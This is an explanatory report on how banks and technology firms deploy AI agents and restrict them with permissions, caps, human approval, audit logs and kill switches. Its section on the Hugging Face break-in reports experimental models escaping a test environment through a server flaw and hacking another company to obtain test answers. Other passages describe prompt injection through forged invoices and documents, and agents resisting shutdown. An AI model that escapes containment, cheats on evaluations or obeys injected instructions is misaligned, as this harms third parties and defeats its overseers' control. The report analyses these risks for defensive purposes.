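# How companies in pharmaceuticals, finance and technology deploy AI agents and where they limit their autonomy

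## What an AI agent is and how a company can limit one

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses its own next steps and uses tools to reach a goal someone has given it. The language model takes in text and produces text, and is the same kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database search, an email account or a payment system. Banks, drug makers and technology companies now give agents jobs that take several steps, such as reconciling trades, drafting documents for regulators or changing computer code. They also restrict what the agents may read, change, pay for or decide.

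The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes. The programmer Simon Willison complained in *Building effective agents* that most people who use the term assume everyone shares their definition. His post recommends a December 2024 guide of the same name by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The guide reserves the term for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. It uses "workflow" for systems in which programmers have set the path in advance and the model only fills in certain steps.

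### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. Software around the model passes it this goal and a list of the available tools, and the model picks a first action, such as transcribing the first photo. It does this by producing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model works from next. The model then goes on to extract the vendor and the amount, choose a category and submit the claim in the same way. If the expense system flags the hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, a simple script would stop, but the agent may ask the employee whether it can look up the cap in the expense policy on a shared drive, and revise its plan after reading the policy.

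The loop ends when the task is complete, when the model needs something from a person, or when it reaches a stopping condition such as a maximum number of rounds. The model never accesses the expense system directly. It produces requests, which other software carries out or refuses.

A chatbot with the same receipts could explain how to file them, but the employee would still do the filing and might notice that the advice was wrong. An agent's error can directly cause a wrong payment. Ashank Desai, chairman of the Indian IT company Mastek, describes this in the Financial Express as a shift from "output risk to action risk". Conventional automation also acts, but it follows rules that a programmer wrote beforehand, such as paying an invoice if the amount matches the purchase order and otherwise sending it to a clerk. It treats the same input the same way every time and cannot handle an input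 that nobody foresaw.

Workflows sit between the two. *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents* (Bulycheva and Schmedders, 2026) gives the example of a law firm that wants to speed up contract review. An agent given the whole job would choose which sections to read, when to search the firm's precedents and how to word the memo. In a workflow, fixed code identifies the contract type and governing law. A series of narrow model calls then extracts the termination, liability and confidentiality clauses, rules compare these with the firm's policy, the model drafts a summary, and a senior lawyer signs it off. The firm can then explain to a client or regulator how it reached its recommendation. It can also predict the cost, whereas an agent may make hundreds of paid model calls for a single request. Anthropic advises developers to reserve agents for open-ended problems whose steps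 can't be set in advance, because agents cost more and their errors can compound. In an example from IMDA, an agent that invents a stock figure in an early step can go on to order far too much inventory.

Most company systems combine predefined workflows with agents, so a system announced as an "agent" may have very little freedom. OCBC, a Singaporean bank, uses what it calls an agentic system in its private bank to read clients' tax filings, property documents and company reports and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. The system starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it, each agent in it has one narrow task, and staff validate the result.

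### The limits a company can set

IMDA separates the range of actions an agent can take from how freely it decides among them, and the two vary independently. A software agent that is free to search any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change any of them, can do little damage. Another agent may be able to edit files and browse the web but need a person's approval for each step.

The basic way to limit what an agent can do is through permissions, which are rights to read certain data or take certain actions, enforced by the company's systems. Reading and writing are separate permissions. An agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it, but it can still leak what it reads. *Least privilege* is the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. An invoice agent, for example, needs access to invoices and purchase orders but not to payroll. Bengio, Kankanhalli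 and colleagues (2026), who compared guidance and industry practice in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, count least privilege among the points of clearest agreement. They want a stricter version than the traditional one for agents, in which permissions change with the current task instead of staying fixed from launch.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes what can happen when a company does not limit an agent's access. In its scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts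 and approve payments. These actions trigger no alerts because they appear in the records as the trusted agent's normal work.

Caps limit how much an agent can do with the permissions it has. A company can cap individual payments, total daily payments, the number of tool calls or running time, and it can issue credentials that expire when the job ends. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, declares a ceiling for its payroll agent before each monthly run, equal to the sum of base salaries plus a margin.

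People can oversee an agent in two ways. Under *human approval*, often called "human in the loop", a person must agree before an action takes effect. Under *human monitoring*, or "human on the loop", the agent acts while a person watches and can step in. Approval slows the work, and it protects only if the approvers read what they approve. Monitoring is faster, but an agent can finish several actions before the person watching has understood the first. IMDA describes a range of oversight in which a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical ones, or just observes and perhaps audits afterwards. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, combines several of these levels by default. It can read files without approval but needs permission to edit them, and that permission expires at the end of the session. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners insist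 that the system's designer or operator, never the agent, must set these limits.

An *agent identity* is an account that gives the agent its own credentials. Without one, the agent uses an employee's login, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent or the employee changed a record. IMDA wants every agent identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and says that, as a rule of thumb, employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The *audit log* records what the agent accessed, what it did and who approved it. The agent must not be able to alter this log. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent with write access to the whole file system to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

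The last control is a *kill switch*, which quickly disconnects an agent from the systems it uses. Bengio and colleagues argue that the switch has to run outside the agent's control, since a sufficiently capable agent may resist or get around a shutdown. They also describe milder steps, such as slowing the agent's tool calls, pausing it or cutting it off from sensitive resources. Neither a kill switch nor these milder steps can recall a payment that has already left the bank.

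### Why an instruction is weaker than an enforced limit

A company could write most of these limits into the prompt, the text instructions that the model receives, such as never to pay more than $500 or touch the payroll. But the model reads these instructions along with everything else it is given, including the invoice. A fraudulent invoice could contain a line in tiny type saying that the finance director has lifted the limit. Hiding malicious instructions in material that an agent has to process is called prompt injection. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text, monitors live traffic for attacks and hires outsiders to try to break in, but still offers no guarantee of protection. Instructions can also fail without an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may bypass them to reach a goal.

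If the payment system enforces the limit, it matters much less whether a false invoice misleads the model. The model can still request a payment of $4,800, but the payment system refuses any request from this account above $500. IMDA therefore tells companies to block a tool outright where they can, instead of instructing the agent not to use it, and to build any required sequence of steps into the workflow. Another reason it gives is that a system-level rule is the same for all users, even though they write different prompts.

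Enforced limits have weaknesses. They depend on the judgment of the person who set them, and a check that runs only at start-up can leave a permission in force long after it should have expired. A rule can also be too broad. For example, a developer may have allowed CodeBuddy to fetch a certain web page, and a later command may fetch the same page and then write an unexpected file. Tencent adds monitoring that can require new approval in such cases. IMDA thinks a second model may work better as a filter for harms that are hard to define in a rule, such as offensive content. Permission systems also can't catch mistakes an agent makes within its permitted range.

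### One misread invoice under four settings

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. A known supplier sends a bill for $48.00. Because the scan is poor, the agent either puts the decimal point one place too far to the right and reads $480, or misses the point and reads $4,800. The table gives the overpayment under four settings.

| What the agent may do | Bill read as $480 | Bill read as $4,800 |
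|---|---|---|
| Read only | $0, but a wrong figure in a summary | $0, but a wrong figure in a summary |
| Propose payments | $0 if the approver checks the bill, $432 if not | $0 if the approver checks the bill, $4,752 if not |
| Pay known suppliers below $500 alone | $432 | Goes to a person: $0 or $4,752, as above |
| Pay anything | $432 | $4,752 |

In the third row, the cap does not stop the smaller error. It keeps each unsupervised mistake below $500 but does not limit the total. If this supplier's invoices all have the same awkward layout and the agent misreads thirty of them in the same way, the company overpays by $12,960, though no payment reaches the threshold. A second cap of $2,000 a day would stop the agent after four such payments, with $1,728 lost. The setting also depends on how the software defines "known supplier". The agent must not be able to edit the list of suppliers and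 their bank accounts, or a forged invoice could trick it into adding the sender.

The risk of a mistaken payment depends on whether the company can recover the money, as well as on the amount. A supplier it has used for ten years will probably refund $4,752 or set it against the next order, so the larger error may lead only to a phone call and some embarrassment. If $432 goes to a fraudster who empties the account the same afternoon, the company loses the money. A company that sorted payments by amount alone would check the larger one and let the smaller one through. IMDA lists payments among irreversible actions, along with permanently deleting data and sending messages. It adds that an action may be hard to undo because it creates an obligation, as signing a contract does.

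Dayos, a Singaporean company that sells agents for office work, limits the agent on its own IT help desk according to the type of request. It scored each type on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are more cautious. They recommend confining agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practice matures. Terminal 3's payroll agent already does work well outside those limits.

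Most of what the public knows about agents in companies comes from parties with something to gain. A company's statement is good evidence of what it has decided to allow, but much weaker evidence that the arrangement works. A supplier's case study shows that a product exists and what it is for, but the supplier chooses the figures. Cyber Sierra, whose case appears in IMDA's guidance, reports cutting a task from over 100 hours to 15 minutes for a client it does not name. Press reports from unnamed sources can reveal restrictions that a company would not announce, though outsiders usually cannot check the details. Surveys record what respondents say about their employers, and because "agent" has no settled meaning, the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Academic studies disclose their methods and can measure error rates directly, but often on tasks simpler than a bank's or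 on models that companies have since replaced. There are few independent tests of the systems on sale. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that developers each have their own way of testing their agents' resistance to prompt injection, and that nobody independently verifies the results.

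## Goldman Sachs and BNY: agents in bank operations

CNBC reported in February 2026 that Anthropic engineers had spent six months inside Goldman Sachs, the New York investment bank, building agents with its staff. The agents use Anthropic's Claude models and are intended to account for trades and vet new clients. BNY, a New York bank that holds and moves assets for other institutions, had by then given more than a hundred agents their own logins and human managers. The two banks differ most in who may build with AI. Goldman now reserves coding tools largely for its engineers, while BNY encourages all its staff to build agents on a platform it controls.

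### Two jobs at Goldman

Both jobs seem to suit ordinary software, which can collect data and compare it with a database without any language model. Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer, answered this objection in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. Fixed rules can handle a high share of the cases, he said, but thousands of people still do this work because there are exceptions. If a bank processes hundreds of millions of transactions a day and 1% don't fit the rules, it has thousands of exceptions. (At that volume it would in fact have millions.)

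When Goldman makes a trade, it enters the trade in its own ledger, the firm on the other side sends a confirmation, and a bank statement shows the money that arrived. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told American Banker that much of the work in trade accounting is comparing these records, which accountants call reconciliation. For example, the ledger might show $2,000,000 due for a sale of bonds while the statement shows $1,999,250. A fixed rule, which passes trades when the figures agree, flags the $750 difference. The agent then reads the confirmation and finds a $750 fee mentioned in a line of free text. A simple program can check this explanation by confirming that the payment and the fee add up to the ledger amount. An employee then decides whether to accept the fee, and the ledger remains the authoritative record throughout.

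Before Goldman takes on a client, it has to establish who the client is, who owns it and whether its money may come from crime, a duty known as "know your customer". The applicant submits identity documents, company registrations and ownership papers. Software using fixed rules compares the details with databases and checks for missing items. If something doesn't fit, such as a driving licence that is about to expire, the agent reads the documents and decides whether the bank needs another one. Argenti gave the example of a company in which the applicant and the applicant's spouse both own shares. The agent has to notice that they are co-owners and that the spouse needs a separate check. An employee makes the final decision on the client.

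Argenti says the agent makes "micro decisions within boundaries", but Goldman has not published the boundaries. It is unclear, for example, whether the agent may write to a client for a missing document or only suggest that an employee do so. Bandyopadhyay credits Goldman with keeping a human in the loop. He expects the agent to do the repetitive reading and comparing so that people can concentrate on exceptions and final decisions, whereas Argenti wants the agent to handle exceptions. Both could be right if the agent resolves simple exceptions and passes hard ones to employees, but the bank would then also depend on the agent, or on some rule, to tell the two apart.

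Mistakes in trade accounting are easier to catch than mistakes in onboarding. Software can compare an extracted amount with the ledger, as Bandyopadhyay points out, but there is no similar record for checking whether a set of ownership papers is complete. The papers also come from the people the bank is vetting, so a forged company registration could contain hidden instructions to the agent (a prompt injection). When American Banker asked Argenti whether computers might be easier to fool than people, he replied that people are the weakest link in security, especially after lunch or at the end of a shift. That may be true of ordinary forgeries, but hidden instructions have no effect on a tired clerk. Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, says that Claude attributes every output to its source and that Anthropic has trained it to admit uncertainty, but he gave no error rate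 for trade accounting or onboarding.

### What Goldman has put into use

Goldman came to these agents through software development. According to Finextra's *Goldman adopts measured approach to roll out of AI*, in March 2025 the bank was experimenting with agents but had not deployed them across the firm, and was still working out which extra controls they needed. Its developers were already using Claude with Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition. A developer set the specification, regulatory limits and intended result. The agent then wrote and tested the code, and people reviewed it. Argenti says this persuaded him that Claude could carry out tasks as well as suggest code. For the two new agents, engineers from both companies watched employees at their computers to find where work got stuck.

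Neither agent appears to have gone live, though Goldman may be using them without announcing it. American Banker described a plan, and in July 2026 *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) listed the partnership with Anthropic among Wall Street's agent projects but reported no launch. Even in software, where Goldman started earlier, *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper* (American Banker, 2026) still described the bank in June as piloting autonomous engineering.

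Argenti's best-known figure is that, with agents, the same group of people can handle five to ten times as many cases. Without a published count of cases before and after, this is a forecast. He also plans to use agents in procurement, lending and vendor management, and to have others watch the markets overnight for the sales staff, but these uses are further off.

### Goldman takes coding tools back from its traders

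For months in 2026, Goldman let bankers and traders use Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub tools. Internal guidance that the bank updated in October limits both to engineers and "strats", employees who work between trading, quantitative research and software engineering. Bloomberg, which saw the guidance, reported this at the start of November in an article reprinted by NDTV as *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Coding Tools For Traders, Bankers*. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that traders had used the tools to monitor client trading flows, model market changes and positions, and produce text and graphics. Some traders are frustrated by the restriction.

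The bank had been promoting the practice only three months earlier, in July, when Argenti praised "vibe coding" by traders and bankers. They described a program in ordinary language, let the AI write it, and then passed it to one of Goldman's 12,000 engineers for improvement. Nick Carcaterra, a spokesman, now describes those months as a period of experimentation. He said that, after weighing productivity, risk management and other factors, the bank gives tools to "those who are best suited to leverage them for the long term".

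He mentioned no incident and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the traders' programs failed, cost too much or left the engineers with too much to repair. Bloomberg reported the decision alongside banks' wider worries about cybersecurity, cost and productivity, and other US banks were tightening their own limits on agents in the same period. One possible risk is that programs have gaps only their authors know about. For example, a trader could write a program that estimates the desk's position but leaves out trades booked after five o'clock. The trader would allow for the gap, but a colleague who takes over the program a year later may not know about it.

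The restriction is also consistent with Goldman's earlier practice. According to Mint's *Goldman Sachs deploys its first generative AI tool across the firm*, by 2024 the bank had banned ChatGPT and confined its own generative AI to one internal platform, with controls to stop models from showing employees data they weren't authorized to see. Argenti admitted that this had frustrated people who wanted to move faster. Earlier in 2026, Goldman also restricted its Hong Kong staff's use of Claude. In October, according to Constantin's *Goldman’s Marco Argenti* (2026), Argenti put 12,000 employees in the bank's first wave of AI, the same number that Bloomberg gives for Goldman's engineers.

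Traders still have access to some AI. The new rule covers coding tools, and Goldman also has a general assistant that combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet. The bank's praise for Claude is somewhat less persuasive because Goldman was a lead underwriter of Anthropic's initial public offering, although the restriction went against that interest.

### BNY's Eliza platform

BNY holds $59.4 trillion in assets for institutions around the world and moves about $2.5 trillion a day, according to *The making of a frontier firm* by Microsoft, which supplies the bank with cloud computing and office software. OpenAI (2025), which supplies some of the bank's models, gives another detailed account. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, sits on OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *AI in the C-suite* (2026).

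Eliza is BNY's internal AI platform. Employees use it to write prompts, choose among models from several suppliers, work with approved data, and build and share agents. The same permissions and oversight apply whichever model they choose. Employees must complete a course before using the platform. At first, only the employee who built an agent could see it. Some teams can now share their agents with up to ten colleagues, a cap that limits how many people a faulty agent can mislead.

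Several groups at BNY review an idea before it becomes a production system. A data use review board brings in specialists in privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property, among others. A release board then reviews the project again before launch, and a senior council takes the novel or high-impact cases. According to Microsoft, the process has sixteen steps in all. BNY also ranks its employees at three levels of AI proficiency, the highest of which, "pioneer", requires formal training and a test (Estrada, 2026, *BNY skipped the ‘tokenmaxxing’ craze. Here’s what AI metrics it tracks instead*). Access to the more advanced models depends on expertise, although the bank's motto is "AI for everyone, everywhere, and for everything".

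*BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that 20,000 BNY employees were building agents by December 2025, and more than half the staff by April 2026. Many of these agents may be small tools for personal use. BNY counts its production systems separately. It had 117 "AI solutions" in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *BNY Accelerates Deployment of AI Solutions and Agents* (2025), and about 220 at the end of March 2026.

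The latest figure for BNY is more than 400, but reports disagree about what it includes. In November 2026 PYMNTS, a news site for the payments industry, wrote that BNY runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions through Eliza. On its web page *Technology & Innovation*, BNY includes predictive analytics, automation and anomaly detection in the 400 and mentions Eliza separately. Much of that could be conventional software that predicts or sorts and never chooses its own next step. ПРАЙМ's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian agency's summary of an interview with BNY's finance chief, reports about 400 "AI agents", which is probably the same count under another name.

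### BNY's digital employees

A "digital employee" at BNY is usually a bundle of agents that share one identity. The bank gives each bundle a login and an email address so it can "operate as a human would" in the bank's systems, as Vince said in Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Each also has an avatar, a staff directory entry with an employee number, and a human supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. Digital employees can communicate with one another, according to El Economista's *Bancos de Wall Street aceleran uso de asistentes digitales* (2026). Vince compares the way a supervisor checks the quality of one digital employee's work, Payment Pete's, to a performance review.

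BNY's most recent official count is about 140, for 31 March 2026. Ben Harrison, an executive at the bank's Pershing subsidiary, gave a figure of 160 at a conference that month, according to The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices*. He may have included some that were not yet in service. The number is probably higher now, since BNY planned to keep adding more.

The first digital employee for payments, which BNY built in spring 2025, has a narrow job. The payments team had been making thousands of manual corrections a day to missing country codes, malformed addresses and garbled routing fields. Older software robots had not helped much, because someone had to script each step through every screen and then keep repairing the scripts. The digital employee reads the supplier's address on a cross-border payment and uses a mapping service to check whether "York" means the city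 in England or a place of that name in South Africa or Western Australia. It then verifies the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. Another digital employee handles questions from clients. If a fund manager in Hong Kong asks at two in the morning, New York time, why a transfer has not settled, it collects the records from several systems and drafts a reply, which a human manager reviews before it goes out.

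Both cases combine human approval with least privilege, since the agent may read and prepare but may not complete the last step alone. BNY has not published such limits for its other digital employees, which work on tasks such as reconciliation, anomaly detection and code repair. Axios describes them as running "autonomously or semi-autonomously", so the rule for payments may not apply to all of them.

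Microsoft reports that payment checks that used to take five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. Microsoft does not make clear whether the 30 seconds include human review. If they do, the reviewer has very little time to notice that the agent has chosen the wrong York. The case study also does not report how many wrong corrections reviewers caught or missed.

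In the same account, the payments team noticed that reviewers were sending back some of the agent's responses, and concluded that the responses were correct and the reviewers were following old habits. It responded with coaching, recalibration and retraining. The team may have been right, but sending a response back is also the clearest sign that a reviewer is reading the work, so a bank needs good evidence that the agent was correct before it trains reviewers to stop.

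Estrada's figures from BNY's finance chief, Dermot McDonogh, cover more of the bank. AI writes roughly half of the bank's code, drafts about half of its annual account plans, supports 25% of client onboarding and reviews roughly 70% of payment screenings for restricted parties. These figures measure how often AI takes part in the work but don't show how often it acts without a person.

### Who may build, and who answers for the result

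Goldman restricts development to people who already work under code review and who will still be there to maintain a program later. The drawback is that the people who know a problem best can no longer build the first version of a solution themselves. BNY lets many more people build and tries to limit the harm from their mistakes through permissions, restrictions on sharing and reviews before launch. The bank prepares employees with a 40-hour course during paid working time, which about 2,300 have completed, and its review boards have to keep up with the ideas of about 20,000 or more builders.

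The two banks differ less than they seem to, because they give employees different tools. Claude Code writes and runs programs, which on an ordinary work computer can do much of what the user can do. An Eliza agent can use only the data and tools that the platform offers. A BNY employee who builds an agent to read charts in PDF files therefore has less power than a Goldman trader had with Claude Code in July, and letting 20,000 people build such agents is less risky than it sounds. BNY also builds Claude into its operational workflows, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026), so the difference does not come from the model.

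MUFG, the Japanese banking group, has concentrated on how its developers access the models. PYMNTS reported in November that it had built an in-house alternative to Claude Code. That account is probably incomplete, because according to FinWave Japan's *MUFG、AWSと生成AI活用を加速、全従業員が使いこなす「AIネイティブ企業」へ* (2026), the group's main bank has also set up Claude Code itself for software development. Its developers use it through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that the bank has configured to meet its own privacy and security requirements. This lets the bank use an outside company's coding agent and still control where its data goes. According to Mynavi News' *三菱UFJ銀行、日本IBMなど4社、AI駆動型開発による金融システム変革に向けた戦略的パートナーシップ締結* (2026), the bank also signed a partnership in July with Red Hat, IBM Japan and its own IT subsidiary to use AI throughout the design, testing and maintenance of its systems, including mainframes.

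Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and, PYMNTS reports, holds them responsible for the code they add to the bank's shared codebase. The rule is easy to apply and makes clear whom to ask when something breaks, but it does not block bad code the way a permission can block a payment. It works only if developers read and understand what the assistant has written, which gets harder as the assistant writes more. The rule could also be combined with any of the other three policies, since someone must also answer for the programs that Goldman's engineers and BNY's builders produce. Bandyopadhyay makes the same point about the bank as a whole, which remains accountable to its regulators no matter what it hands over to AI.

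### What the banks say about headcount

Argenti says that when developers become more efficient, he generally won't cut their jobs, because he always has new projects for them. Goldman is retraining its trade accounting and onboarding staff, for instance in how to write prompts. He expects "job shifts" and concedes that a company can also choose to take the efficiency gains as savings. In May, John Waldron, the likely successor to Goldman's chief executive, more bluntly described the bank as a "human assembly line" ripe for automation.

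The promised gain in capacity would probably change some jobs. If 100 people can handle five times as many cases and the number of cases only doubles, 40 people are enough. The other 60 would need different work, and Goldman has not said how many such jobs it expects to have.

BNY says publicly that AI leads to more hiring. Vince argued in American Banker's *BNY CEO says AI is a jobs creator, not a destroyer* (2026) that savings in one area let a bank invest elsewhere, and that companies that embrace AI will grow faster and employ more people. McDonogh told Estrada that BNY had not "reduced the footprint" but was doing more with it. The bank has about 47,000 employees and, according to Microsoft, still hires thousands of people a year. That hiring figure doesn't show whether the workforce is growing, because it excludes people who leave.

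BNY is also preparing for a diamond-shaped workforce, with fewer people doing routine processing at the bottom and more doing analysis in the middle. It is developing a "Digital Employee Agency", a formal process for deciding whether work should go to an employee, a contractor or a digital employee. A bank can reduce its entry-level jobs this way without dismissing anyone.

BNY cites revenue per employee as evidence of the benefit. It rose 19%, from $338,000 in 2022 to $401,000 in 2025. Pre-tax income per employee rose 44%. But BNY launched Eliza only in 2024 and its first payments digital employee in spring 2025, so for much of that period neither could have had a large effect. Interest rates and asset prices also affect a custody bank's income.

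## How US banks tightened limits on agents in 2026

While Goldman was deciding which employees could build with AI, other US banks were restricting the agents themselves. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, and banks began to ask whether their own agents could do the same. In September, customers also began giving new consumer agents their bank passwords.

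### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never planned to release, could break into computer systems. The models had no direct internet access. Their only link to it was an internal server that fetched software packages for them to install. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and cheated by breaking into its systems to get them.

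Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI's statement, without knowing whose models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder spread through several internal systems over a weekend and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands, so the company used a model it could run on its own computers.

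OpenAI later found that its models had also used accounts on four other online services during the attack. The company had seen warning signs weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the filters that normally stop high-risk cyber activity. A bank's agent that sorts loan documents would normally have those safeguards and is not asked to hack anything, so the incident is weak evidence of how likely such an agent is to attack another company. It is better evidence about containment, because OpenAI had isolated the models with technical barriers and they still got out through the one opening it had left them. The software a bank uses to enforce limits can also have flaws, so the bank needs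 a second barrier.

### New limits on the banks' own agents

After the incident, several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to study how the models had escaped and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses. A Reuters story of 23 November 2026, published in the Hindustan Times and in Business Standard as *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), describes what the banks have changed or are still testing. Its sources said no bank had suffered such an incident.

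Reuters bases its account of the measures on unnamed sources and does not link any measure to a particular bank. The table gives the number of sources for each measure. Reuters does not give the total number of sources, so the same four people may be behind every claim with four sources.

| Measure | Failure it guards against | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Separating agents from critical systems | An agent with a minor job, or an attacker who controls it, reaches the payment system | Four |
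| Narrower credentials and fewer permitted activities | An agent uses access that its task never required | Two |
| Keeping test environments apart from daily operations | An agent under test changes real accounts | Two |
| Limits on running time | An agent keeps trying ways around an obstacle | One |
| Limits on workload | An agent repeats an error across thousands of cases | One |
| Keeping passwords, logs and security controls out of agents' reach | An agent gives itself more access or erases the evidence | Three |
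| Detecting agents that use an employee's credentials | The log attributes an agent's action to a person | Four |
| Kill switches | A faulty agent, or a process it started, keeps running | Four |
| Backup processes | Loan processing or fraud checks stop when the agent does | One |

Separating systems matters most when another control has already failed. OpenAI's models moved through the company's research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. If a bank's mortgage agent got past its first barrier in the same way, it should still have no route to the payment system.

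OpenAI's models also needed a lot of computing to get out, so a limit on running time might have ended the attempt. But such a limit makes agents less useful for long jobs. In June, Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, said the bank would have agents in 2026 that could run for an hour or two (Quartz, 2026). This is compatible with the Reuters report, which does not say how long the new limits are or whether JPMorgan is among the banks that set them.

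One of Reuters' sources said banks now treat agents more like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits, much as BNY already does with its digital employees. These limits work only while an agent uses its own account. An agent searching a shared folder might find and use a password an employee saved there, and banks are still studying how to detect this.

Keeping logs where an agent can't access them helps both during and after an incident. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack because it had a record of the attacker's actions. Some of the banks' protections in the table for passwords, logs and security controls existed before July, and the banks have since tested, reinforced or extended them.

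A kill switch has to stop the processes an agent has created as well as the agent itself. For example, if an agent has set up a job that sends a file to another system every night, disconnecting the agent will leave the job running. The banks are therefore looking for ways to identify these processes.

Shutting down an agent can also do harm. If a bank disconnects one that checks transfers for fraud, it has to hold the transfers or let them through unchecked, unless employees or older software can take over. Banks are testing such backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Without them, whoever can shut down the agent has a strong reason to wait, which leaves a misbehaving agent running longer.

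Testing an agent before launch can't replace these controls. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work for a US bank regulator, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing didn't reveal. An agent can also combine permitted steps in a harmful way. For example, an agent allowed to read client files and send email could email a client's file to a stranger, even if each permission had passed its own test. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, says in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) that auditors must test the whole sequence of steps, including unexpected paths. He also says a company should reassess its controls whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the agent's mandate.

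### Outside agents in customers' accounts

A third-party agent is one that a customer or another company runs and that tries to use a firm's systems. A bank can limit its own agents but does not control a customer's assistant. This became a pressing problem after Meta launched Muse in September 2026. Muse is a personal agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and make purchases. OpenAI's Dots followed a few weeks later. Some customers gave such agents their bank usernames and passwords.

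A bank recognises customers by what they know or have, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. If a customer passes both to an agent, the bank receives the same credentials it would receive from the customer. The agent then has all the customer's permissions, with no limits or audit trail of its own, as National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains.

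If the agent then moves $5,000 to another bank, the customer's bank sees the same login and transfer whether the customer asked for the transfer, the agent misunderstood a question about savings rates, or a fraudulent web page misled the agent.

A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' credentials, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. But a senior bank official told Axios that banks have trouble telling agents apart and knowing whether an agent is following its customer's wishes, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because a bank may notice that software is filling in a form faster than any person could type and still not know what the customer asked for.

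The safer option is open banking, in which a company such as Plaid connects a customer's account to other apps. The customer can log in through the bank's own site and authorise the connection. The bank can then restrict it to reading certain data. Some customers give Plaid their bank password instead, which brings back some of the risk. Most of the institutions below distinguish between reading data and moving money, but their rules differ.

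| Institution | Position on outside agents, October 2026 | What it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Does not let them log in with a customer's credentials | Reading some data, such as balances, through open banking providers |
| Citi | Does not let them log in or make transactions on its digital platforms | Limited, read-only access through certain open banking providers |
| Bank of America | Limits their access to consumer deposits | Working with AI providers so that a person approves money leaving an account |
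| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them from its platforms | No exceptions reported |
| Wells Fargo | Does not block them outright | Use at the customer's own risk, under terms effective 24 November |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Planning connections that can read balances but not move money |

The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports Bank of America's position, and unnamed sources described Morgan Stanley's to Axios. Several press reports list Wells Fargo among the banks that restrict agents, but its new terms permit them and allow the bank to limit or end their access at any time. The bank also disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do, so its customers can use them more easily but have less protection.

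Schwab, a brokerage, plans to use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects AI applications to outside tools and data. As International Business Times' *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out, a read-only restriction would come from the permissions Schwab applies, because the protocol itself does not impose one.

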